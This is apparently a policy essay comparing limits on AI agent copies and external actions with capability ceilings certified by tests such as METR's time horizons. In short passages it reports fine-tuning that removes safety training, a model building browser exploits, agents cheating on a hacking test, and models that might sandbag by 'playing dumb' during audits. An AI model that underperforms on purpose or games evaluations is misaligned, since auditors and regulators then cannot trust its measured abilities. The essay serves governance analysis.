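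This line is very low. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold for data centres at 10^20 FLOP/s (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). That threshold is more than 6,000 times as high as this line, and at 25 percent use it is enough compute to run 2.5 million copies.

Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and move them into declared facilities. The country would give an international technical body a register of the chips, with their locations and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Any transfer of AI chips would need two weeks' notice and the body's approval.

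Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they couldn't verify a cluster's use, its operator would have to switch it off.

The drafters set the line at 16 chips mainly with training in mind. Under favourable assumptions, a cluster of that size takes about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring would begin, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban would begin. Few private individuals own that many chips. The drafters also think enforcement would get harder as the line dropped. Authorities can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They may or may not find one with 1,000, and finding fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

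The agreement would let people keep using existing models without limiting the number of agents, and inspectors would mostly check that nobody was training a new model. The drafters accept that nobody can stop people from running open models that have already been released. They also think dangerous use of an existing model is much harder to detect than the training of a new one.

A regulator could still use the register for a volume limit by adding up all the chips that belong to one principal. But nobody would have to register a cluster of exactly 16 H100s, so about 400 copies could run on unregistered chips. Ten such clusters in different cities could run about 4,000. The draft forbids splitting a large cluster to escape the rule, but an inspector would first have to discover that the ten had the same owner.

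### Objections to controlling hardware

Privacy is the most obvious objection. Aguirre replies that the chips would need to report only how much they compute, not their data or models, and that the reporting software could be open to inspection. This answers the objection fairly well for metering, but less well for a treaty that puts inspectors and cameras in private data centres. A government that controls licences could also switch off a newspaper's computers. Aguirre suggests requiring signatures from several independent authorities, which would make that harder.

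Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse their scheme, but answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. That argument doesn't apply to spam and fraud, and few people would accept foreign inspectors in data centres to reduce the number of scam emails.

The rule would also cover smaller and smaller machines. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a threshold that starts at 16 H100s has to drop to one after two and a half years to keep the same effect, and it would eventually cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and say it would be morally undesirable to try. They would avoid the problem by restricting research that makes AI more efficient. Aguirre would instead let an international agency lower the limit over time, which would again mean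 covering home computers.

Chips that companies have already sold have no licensing system, and their owners can refuse an update that adds one. The draft agreement therefore relies on tracking these chips down through sales records, interviews, whistleblowers and, if necessary, the police. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will still matter once new ones outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total.

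For superintelligence this is a strong point, since one hidden project could be enough. A volume limit can tolerate more leakage. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a rule that covered only new chips would gradually cover most hardware, and a fraudster's advantage from old chips would shrink. But any such rule is years away. The draft agreement cites an estimate that chip controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, with less secure versions possible within months.

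### What remains without hardware controls

If governments don't restrict hardware, limits at the receiving services still work, whichever model the agents use. The fraudster with 16 H100s can write 8.6 million messages a day but still needs domains, phone numbers and accounts to deliver them, and open weights don't make any of those cheaper. The scarcity of verified identities, rather than access to a model, then limits cumulative harm.

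These limits can't restrict what agents do before they take an external action. Copies on private machines can share discoveries unseen, or look for flaws in software that their owner has downloaded. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an example of such a search from October. Its researchers gave GLM 5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to produce working one-click attacks on six unfixed releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A receiving service would have nothing to detect until someone used one of these attacks, and one success might be all the attacker needs.

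### Whether a ceiling on skill loses more

Open weights also cause problems for a capability ceiling. If a developer publishes a model after an auditor has certified it as sub-expert, anyone can retrain it, and the certification doesn't cover the new version. Fairly modest retraining can undo any training the developer gave the model to refuse dangerous work. Ansari cites experiments by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning disabled a model's safety training.

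Adding skill that a model never had is harder, but it doesn't take much hardware. Sixteen H100s could do 10^23 FLOP of retraining in about ten weeks at the rate the draft agreement assumes. The draft wouldn't allow anyone to use more than that to modify an existing model, even with monitoring.

A regulator can allow for this by testing the worst version that someone could plausibly make. Aguirre argues that open models should get no exemption and that regulators should assume people will remove any safeguard they can. The test is only effective before the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. It also has to apply in every country. If one country blocks a model's release and developers in another publish an equally skilled one, the block has delayed open access to that level of skill by about three to seven months, going by the current gaps.

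Publishing a model's weights therefore weakens a ceiling on skill more than it weakens a volume limit. Once a retrained model is in circulation, no one can enforce the ceiling, but a mail service can still refuse the 1,001st message. Publication does make it impossible to count the copies, and a volume limit can then do little about what they do in private. A volume limit would do little against harms like the Firefox attacks even without publication, since an attacker may need only one copy and $1,000.

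## What a limit costs legitimate users, and how exemptions could work

A volume limit can seriously delay legitimate users who need thousands of copies of an agent. How much it affects them depends on what the limit counts, because some of the largest groups of agents hardly interact with the outside world.

### A proof that took 10,000 agents

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem is to determine whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down. OpenAI proved that they can, because a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time.

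According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at the same time and found the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version that a computer could verify.

That is at most 10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours. The true figure is somewhat lower, because OpenAI added agents from other problems during the run. Under a limit of 100 copies, 880,000 agent-hours would take 8,800 hours, or about a year, even if the work divided perfectly among them.

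The delay might not scale exactly with the number of agents. OpenAI encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches, then passed the most useful ideas between them. A hundred agents would have to try many of those approaches one after another. But OpenAI was still training the model and switched to a better version partway through. A year-long project would benefit from many such upgrades, so the real delay could be much shorter than a year.

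The same limit wouldn't have affected an earlier result from the same effort, in which nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can also break down. Because of that success, OpenAI decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. The table compares the two projects with a software project described below, assuming the work divides perfectly.

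| Project | Copies | Time taken | With at most 100 copies | With at most 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 10,000 | 88 hours | 1 year | 10 years |
| Euler | Nearly 100 | 50 hours | 50 hours | 3 weeks |
| Rewriting Bun | 64 | 11 days | 11 days | 70 days |

Few organisations could afford a run like the first one. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted, which the programmer Simon Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. A limit of 100 copies would therefore delay a few very expensive projects, while a limit of ten would affect many more people.

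### Software written in parallel

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that about 64 copies of Claude did this in 11 days, for around $165,000 at public prices.

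Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, and says the team would never have spent that long on it. The estimate may be too high, since Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. But the new version passed Bun's whole test suite on six platforms before Sumner adopted it. It also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

For every copy that wrote code, at least two others checked that code for mistakes, and those reviewers would count towards a cap on copies. With a cap of ten, Sumner could have run three teams of one writer and two reviewers. Someone in more of a hurry could drop the reviewers and run ten writers, which would be faster but let more mistakes through. Unlike a cap on external actions, a cap on copies therefore discourages checking.

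A cap on external actions would need to define "external" carefully, though. In the busiest hour, the agents saved 695 sets of changes to the code. If an outside company hosts the code, each save could count as an external action, and the lowest tier in the earlier illustration allows only 160 an hour. The rule should treat storage that a company rents as part of its own systems.

Individual developers are also starting to use many copies of a model at once. Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) describes a tool at an investment firm that runs anywhere from two to more than 100 copies of Claude on one development machine. Under the three-tier example, a programmer who used more than ten copies would have to register.

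A cap might slow these users' work more than it lowers the quality. At the software company Cursor, hundreds of agents work together on one project, some planning and others carrying out small pieces of the plan. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) suspects that the system works well mainly because each agent can devote its whole working memory to one narrow task, rather than because so many run at once. If so, ten agents could work through the same small tasks in turn and produce similar work, but more slowly.

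### Searching for security flaws

Security researchers run many copies of a model because they can't tell in advance which one will find something. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes running Anthropic's model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total, and one found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over a network. That run cost less than $50, but the researchers had to pay for the others too.

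They gave each copy a different file to examine, so that hundreds of copies wouldn't find the same flaw, and ran the copies in isolated environments without internet access. If each run takes two hours, a thousand runs take two hours with a thousand copies and about eight days with ten. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system with more than 100 specialised agents that helped find 16 flaws in Windows, four of them critical.

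Finding flaws faster helps only if somebody fixes them. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April, lets selected organisations use Mythos Preview for defensive work. In its first weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). But by 22 May, Anthropic had reported only about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

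After five months, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings, fewer than the number that were duplicates or withdrawn. A slower search would have done these maintainers little harm, and a cap on reports might even have helped them. But companies that used another Anthropic security tool to repair their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and a cap on copies could have slowed them down.

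### Whether attackers would gain from the limit

Opponents object that defenders would obey such limits and attackers wouldn't. But a cap on the number of copies could favour attackers even if both sides obeyed it. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each run of an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any particular one. An attacker who needs only one flaw will find one after about 50 runs on average, while a defender who wants to find all 20 will need about 3,600. If the cap allows each side ten copies, and each copy completes one run an hour, the attacker needs about five hours and the defender about 15 days.

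Content filters caused a similar problem for Hugging Face during the July intrusion. When the company sent records of the attack to leading commercial models for analysis, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to running GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines. A volume limit wouldn't have blocked those requests because of their content, but it would restrict a defender running a thousand copies as much as an attacker running the same number.

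Supporters of a limit can reply that it would restrict attackers who use commercial models. This is reasonable, because even the state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used Claude. Anthropic could have limited how many copies the group ran, at least until the group opened more accounts.

The reply has become weaker as open models have improved. Crosley (2026) reports in *Project Glasswing* that Anthropic's researchers tested the open model GLM-5.3 on known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, similar to Mythos Preview's rate. Both attackers and defenders can escape the limit by running such a model on their own machines.

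A cap on external actions is easier to justify, because attackers eventually have to reach their targets, while a company searching its own code for flaws needs few or no external actions.

### An email limit that Microsoft withdrew

Microsoft's experience with email shows how much trouble even a fairly high limit on external actions can cause. In April 2024, the company announced that it would limit each mailbox on Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, to 2,000 external recipients in any 24 hours. Microsoft's *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* (2024) says the limit was meant to reduce unfair use and abuse. It counted every recipient of every message, so 100 emails to the same five people would count as 500 recipients.

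Microsoft postponed the limit more than once, then cancelled it "indefinitely" on 6 January 2026. Petri's *Exchange Online Cancels External Recipient Limit Following Customer Feedback* quotes Microsoft's explanation that customers faced "significant operational challenges", especially because its own bulk-sending services were limited.

Few mailboxes would have exceeded the limit, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026), but some of those sent messages that organisations depended on. Microsoft offered a separate service for high volumes, but it cost extra and was hard for non-technical users to set up. One reader's organisation sends renewal notices to about 38,000 companies over five days each year. Under the limit, one mailbox would have needed 19 days to send them.

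Nothing directly replaced the cancelled limit. Microsoft kept its older cap of 10,000 recipients a day per mailbox, which includes internal ones, and a newer limit for each organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) gives the formula for the second:

external recipients a day = 500 × (number of licences)^0.7 + 9,500

| Licences | External recipients a day | Per licence |
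|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 12,006 | 1,201 |
| 100 | 22,059 | 221 |
| 1,000 | 72,446 | 72 |
| 100,000 | 1,590,639 | 16 |

For an organisation with 1,000 mailboxes, this limit is much stricter in total than the cancelled one, which would have allowed two million recipients a day. But it lets a few busy mailboxes use the allowance that the others leave unused, which probably suits most offices better. Even an organisation with one licence could send the 7,600 renewal notices within it. The limit may also have met less resistance because, according to a December 2025 update, Microsoft had paused the schedule for enforcing it on customers with more than 500 licences.

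The formula is generous to small customers, so customers have an incentive to split into smaller ones. A thousand customers with one licence each could together send to ten million recipients a day. Microsoft's changes in autumn 2026 make this harder. According to Microsoft's *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026), trial customers can now reach 500 external recipients a day instead of 5,000, and new paying customers get 10 percent of the normal allowance in the first month and 25 percent in the second. The lower limits also slow down legitimate new businesses, but only for 60 days.

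### Leaving closed environments alone

The simplest way to reduce the burden of a volume limit on legitimate users is to cap only external actions and exempt work inside a closed environment. OpenAI's mathematical agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, so they had little need to change anything outside. The exemption would also help Bun's developers and people searching their own code for flaws.

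This wouldn't help the insurer, whose agents exist to send letters. Smaller laboratories might also struggle to qualify, because they would have to build and maintain an isolated environment. If they can't afford a stored copy of the internet, their agents need a live connection, which they could use to do more than read.

A dishonest operator could use the environment to prepare an attack and carry it out with a few external actions. An operator could also be honestly mistaken about how closed the environment is, as OpenAI was in July. Agents can also share discoveries inside it. Those in the Navier–Stokes effort sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. A regulator could therefore ask an outside team to test the isolation, and require more tests as the number of communicating copies grows.

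### Licences, fees and trading

Licences let an operator exceed the ordinary limit after a review, like the certificate that the FAA proposes for large drone fleets. They suit the insurer, which has a steady workload and staff to deal with a regulator, better than a new company or a volunteer project. A licence holder could sell its unused capacity to customers who couldn't get a licence themselves. To prevent this, the regulator could count each action towards the limits of both the licence holder and the customer who ordered it.

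A fee per action avoids the review, since anyone who pays can take more actions. Suppose the first 1,000 external actions a day are free and each additional one costs a tenth of a cent. The insurer, which takes 720,000 actions a day, would pay $719. A scammer who sends 240,000 messages in a day would pay $239 but take in $24,000 if one message in a thousand earns $100. The fee would have to exceed ten cents to make that scam unprofitable, and the insurer would then pay about $72,000 a day.

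So a fee works against advertising spam that earns almost nothing per message, but not against profitable fraud. It would also push out charities and public bodies that have many people to reach and little money. Charging for complaints instead of messages would better distinguish the insurer from the scammer. If one recipient in 100 complains about the scam and each complaint costs the sender $15, the scammer owes $36,000 a day. If only one in 10,000 complains about the insurer's letters, the insurer owes $1,080. The regulator would have to collect a deposit in advance, because a scammer would abandon the account instead of paying. Rivals might also file false complaints to hurt each other.

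Microsoft's email limits already work partly like a fee, because customers can buy more licences to send more. The price rises steeply, since by the formula above a customer with 1,000 licences would need about 3,000 to double its allowance. Directions on Microsoft (2025) told customers to expect more limits and "further ways to buy out of them". This suggests a conflict of interest when a company both sets a limit and sells exemptions from it.

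Tradable allowances would fix the total number of external actions and let principals buy and sell shares of it. Governments use such schemes for carbon dioxide emissions. The total couldn't grow when more principals arrive, as it could under a limit on each principal. Companies that need few actions could sell their shares to companies with valuable uses, and both would gain.

Trading works for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, but the damage from external actions varies far more. If a message is worth two cents to the insurer and ten cents to a fraudster, the fraudster will outbid the insurer. The regulator would have to restrict trading to principals whose identity it has checked, and even then, a large company could buy allowances to keep them from its competitors. Trading therefore looks like the least promising of the designs here.

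### Temporary increases

Many users exceed a limit only occasionally. The organisation with 38,000 renewal notices needs to exceed the cancelled Microsoft limit by 5,600 recipients a day on five days a year. Those 28,000 extra recipients add less than 4 percent to an annual allowance of 730,000. A regulator could let established principals announce a short increase once or twice a year without asking for permission.

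A notice period would suit annual mailings but not emergencies. Insurers and local governments can't give two weeks' notice of a storm or flood. They would need an immediate increase, with a review afterwards. A fraudster could open an account, claim an emergency and disappear before the review, so only principals with a verified identity and some history should get immediate increases. New organisations would have to wait, as they do under Microsoft's rules.

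### Exemptions for research and defence

Some exemptions depend on who the user is. Microsoft planned to exempt US defence and several other government customers from its email limit, which it later cancelled. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards against hacking. A volume limit could similarly exempt hospitals, universities or security teams.

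Well-known institutions would gain the most from exemptions, because they can easily prove who they are. A volunteer who maintains important software might have no employer or qualification to show. An attacker could pose as a researcher or take over a real researcher's account, and an exemption would make such an account more valuable.

Honest researchers can also cause harm. Almost any exemption for security research would have covered the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. It would be safer to exempt researchers from the cap on copies but keep the cap on external actions. They could then use a thousand agents to search software for flaws, while the maintainers would receive reports at a pace they could handle. Testing a live network takes many external actions, so researchers would need the owner's consent and a separate allowance for each target.

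### The effect on competition

A flat limit favours small firms, at least at first. If every principal can run ten copies of an agent, a one-person company can run as many as a bank. Licences and exemptions reverse this advantage, because a large company can spread the cost of getting one over more work.

Suppose a certificate costs $200,000 a year in staff time and audits. The insurer takes about 263 million external actions a year, so the certificate adds less than a tenth of a cent to each. A young rival with 60,000 actions a day, just above the middle tier in the earlier illustration, would pay about nine tenths of a cent per action, or 12 times as much. It would also lose business while it waited for approval. Indian traders raised the same risk about registration in India.

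Regulators could reduce this advantage by charging for certificates in proportion to volume and by reviewing applications within a fixed time. If a review ran late, the applicant could get a modest increase until the regulator decided. Giving small principals more volume relative to their size, as Microsoft does, would also help, provided that companies under common control count as one principal.

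Limits are harder to apply to the companies that run the models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because they would enforce caps on their customers' agents while running thousands of their own. If their internal agents didn't count toward a cap, these companies could do work at a scale their customers weren't allowed. A regulator would have to apply the same limits and exemptions to the providers' own agents and have someone outside the company check the count.

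## Comparing a volume limit with a ceiling on skill

A ceiling on skill would spare legitimate users most of these burdens. Once an auditor had certified the insurer's claims agent as sub-expert, the insurer could run any number of copies without a licence, a fee or a wait. This works only if the auditor can measure skill and the result stays true long enough to be useful.

### What a certificate has to show

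To certify that a system is below expert level at its intended tasks, an auditor needs a set of tasks, a record of how experts do on them and a fair attempt by the AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already does something close to this, mostly for software work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals do each task as quickly as they can, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
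2. An AI agent tries each task six times, which comes to about 1,000 runs.
3. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, which is fast enough for a regulator, but the results are imprecise. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a law set the ceiling at eight hours, the estimate would be under the limit, but the interval extends so far above eight hours that nobody could say with confidence whether the model was legal.

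METR has since added more long tasks to the test, which lowered the top of that model's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times (METR, 2026). If a model's interval were that wide, its estimate would still have to be below about three and a half hours for an auditor to be confident that its horizon was under eight hours. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR (2026) then corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

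By comparison, a mail service can count messages almost exactly. Its difficulty is in finding out who sent them.

### Which tasks, and whose word

The result also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen than for software. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete without help 46 percent of research tasks that last two to four hours, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to inference. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The same model can therefore be well above expert level at one part of a job and well below it at another. A general agent has no fixed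 list of intended tasks, so the auditor largely decides the outcome by choosing what to test.

Tests can also overstate how useful a model is at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A ceiling based on benchmarks could therefore forbid a model that would struggle at real work.

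A worse mistake is to miss a dangerous skill that a model shows only occasionally. If an agent fails 300 varied tasks in a row, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that its success rate on such tasks is below 1 percent. But a thousand copies together making 240,000 attempts a day, as in the earlier example, could still succeed up to 2,400 times a day, so a low success rate is reassuring only if the number of attempts is also limited.

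A model might also fail on purpose. Watson warns in *Beyond Compute* that models capable of deception could hide their abilities by "playing dumb", and mentions the diesel emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleaner during official tests than on the road. The agents in OpenAI's hacking test instead tried to raise their score by cheating. Auditors can catch that kind of cheating by reading the record of a suspiciously good run, but deliberate failure is harder to detect because it can look exactly like inability.

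Outsiders may not be able to check the auditor's work either. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's reason as protecting information that could help competitors. Any serious test of a leading model would raise the same legitimate concern, whereas the number of emails a company sends is much less of a secret.

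### Skill added after the test

A certificate describes an agent as the auditor tested it. Watson lists several ways to make an agent more capable without retraining its model, such as giving it a web browser, writing software that guides its reasoning, or combining answers from several models. The law may not cover these changes. Caputo points out that the EU's AI Act imposes its systemic-risk duties on "models", although agents and other systems built around models may become a bigger source of risk.

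An owner can also let an agent try many times. If it solves a certain kind of problem in 5 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, 60 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one correct answer. This works only if the owner can tell which answer is correct, as with a program that either runs or doesn't.

In practice, repetition helps less than that because agents fail many tasks every time they try them. METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts could therefore raise the share of tasks it solves from about half to two thirds, but probably not much further.

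### One budget, many copies or a few stronger ones

Letting the model think for longer may do more than letting it try again. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this undermines any rule that judges a model by its training. The argument starts from evidence that using ten times as much computation on a task often helps about as much as using three to ten times as much in training. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

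effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and a user then gives it 10,000 times the usual computation for an important task. Those four extra orders of magnitude are worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training computation. Without any change to its weights, the model performs as if it had been trained with about 10^27 FLOP, roughly 100 times the threshold.

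Ord acknowledges that many methods of using extra computation reach a plateau, where adding more doesn't help. Getting past a plateau takes skilled engineers, so an ordinary user with a large budget may gain little. But developers were raising these plateaus quickly when Ord wrote. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

The same problem applies to a sub-expert certificate. An agent might be below expert level when it spends a dollar on a task and above it when it spends a thousand. An accurate certificate would have to name a budget, such as "sub-expert at up to 100,000 tokens per task", and someone would have to keep users within it, so the ceiling on skill would in effect need a volume limit to work. Ord observes that such a threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

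A limit on copies has the opposite weakness. The 16 H100 chips in the earlier example can run about 400 copies of a large model, but their owner could instead use the same computation to run fewer agents that think more about each step. The last column applies Ord's rule of thumb.

| Agents at once | Computation per step | Equivalent increase in training |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1× | 1× |
| 40 | 10× | 5× |
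| 4 | 100× | 25× |

Under a cap of ten copies, a principal would tend to move towards the bottom row. The four agents would send far fewer messages than the 400, but they would be better at anything that takes careful thought, such as finding a way into a network. A cap on copies can therefore push people from cumulative harm towards skill harm.

The definition of a copy closes part of this gap. An agent that considers 100 answers in parallel and picks the best uses 100 working memories, so it counts as 100 copies. A single long chain of reasoning counts as one copy, but it takes about 100 times as long unless the owner pays for faster output. A principal who isn't in a hurry can therefore still get stronger agents by letting them reason for longer.

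Ord also sees a benefit in this trade-off. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a given level of skill, its developer can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same hardware. The first systems to reach a dangerous level might then be few and expensive, which would give governments some time to study them.

### How quickly the numbers go out of date

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow roughly tenfold a year (12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings, and 2^3.3 ≈ 10).

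Suppose the output of each copy grew just as fast. To hold the total output of a principal's agents constant, a regulator would have to shrink the limit on copies at the same rate:

limit after *t* months = starting limit × 2^(−*t* ÷ 3.6)

The next table starts from 1,000 copies. For comparison, its second row uses the doubling time of about seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025.

| Doubling time | Now | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
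|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1,000 | 315 | 99 | 10 | 1 |
| 7 months | 1,000 | 552 | 305 | 93 | 28 |

In the first row, a company that starts with a thousand agents has only one after three years. The limit would fall by almost a fifth every month, so no legislature could write it into law as a fixed number.

The trend is more certain than any one model's score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A regulator could therefore be somewhat confident about how fast to tighten a limit, but much less confident about where to set it at first.

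### Why a longer horizon isn't the same as more output

The assumption behind the table is probably wrong for most work. A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how many tasks it does. METR, for example, counts solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

If the horizon of the insurer's agents grew tenfold, each would still send about 30 letters an hour. They would probably make fewer mistakes, but a letter that takes a clerk two minutes is already well within their ability. Cutting the number of copies from 1,000 to 99 would leave about nine tenths of the letters unwritten.

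Even for harder work, output tends to grow more slowly than the horizon. METR explains that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over. An agent may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to sort out. In Naam's comparison, OpenAI's figure for its own research grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

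Some tenfold increases in time horizon are also easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

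On the other hand, a longer horizon can make a previously impossible task possible, raising output from zero. This matters when agents search for security flaws but hardly at all when they send spam. A cap on copies may therefore have to shrink as agents improve. A cap on external actions can stay roughly the same, unless agents also get much better at writing messages that deceive people.

### How long a certificate lasts

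A certificate that an agent is below a skill ceiling also goes out of date quickly, because the tools around the model can improve even though its weights don't change. Suppose better tools double a certified agent's horizon every 7.2 months, half as fast as the overall trend. An agent with a four-hour horizon when tested would then reach an eight-hour ceiling in just over seven months. The certificate should therefore expire, perhaps six months after the test, or sooner if the agent's tools change significantly.

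A fixed ceiling also excludes more and more of the models people want to use. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest measured time horizon was about five hours in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had one of about 12 hours. An eight-hour ceiling would have allowed the best model at the start of the year but forbidden its successor a few weeks later.

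Forecasts don't solve this problem. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this was much too low. In November, METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. It used a new and harder set of tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the January forecast may have been close. Regulators setting a ceiling a year ahead would face the same uncertainty.

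### What a mistake costs

Most mistakes in setting a volume limit cause harm in proportion to their size and can be reversed. If a regulator allows 2,000 scam messages a day when the right limit was 1,000, the number of victims roughly doubles, and the regulator can lower the limit the following month. If the limit is too low, legitimate work takes longer, as with the mathematical proof that would have taken about a year with 100 copies.

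A certificate allows or bars a model entirely, so an auditor's mistake affects every copy. The developer of a harmless model that wrongly fails loses the whole product, while a dangerous model that wrongly passes has permission to run everywhere. The regulator can withdraw the certificate, but that may be too late to prevent a serious attack, and it achieves little if the weights are already public.

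Volume limits lose this advantage when a single success is enough to cause the harm, because a regulator who reduces the limit afterward is too late to prevent it.

### How soon each rule could start

Volume limits could start sooner than a ceiling on skill, because model providers already limit requests and mail services already count messages. Tracing accounts to people is the slow part. India's trading rule took almost 14 months to apply in full, and a limit on AI agents would probably take longer. A rule covering only a few large services could still start within months.

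For software tasks, an auditor could start with tests like METR's. Other professions would need their own tasks and experts. Legislators would also have to decide which experts set the standard, because METR warns that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish its tasks faster than the professionals it hired.

A ceiling also needs some of the same record-keeping as a volume limit. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies can break almost any rule that slows AI development by doing forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. Lifland proposes that companies report what they use their computing power for and that independent auditors verify the reports. Similarly, a government that forbids expert-level agents has to know that nobody is running one on an undeclared cluster, which it can't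 learn by testing a model once.

### Limits that tighten as skill rises

A regulator could combine the two rules by letting the test decide how many copies a principal may run. One possible formula allows 1,000 copies of an agent with a horizon of one hour and fewer as the horizon rises:

copies allowed = 1,000 × (1 hour ÷ tested horizon)^*a*

The exponent *a* sets how steeply the limit falls as the horizon grows. Doubling the horizon halves the limit if *a* is 1, but the horizon has to quadruple to halve the limit if *a* is 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 is a good test of the formula because METR's 12-hour estimate of its horizon had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

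| Tested horizon | Copies allowed if *a* = 1 | Copies allowed if *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (low end) | 189 | 434 |
| 12 hours (estimate) | 83 | 289 |
| 66 hours (high end) | 15 | 123 |

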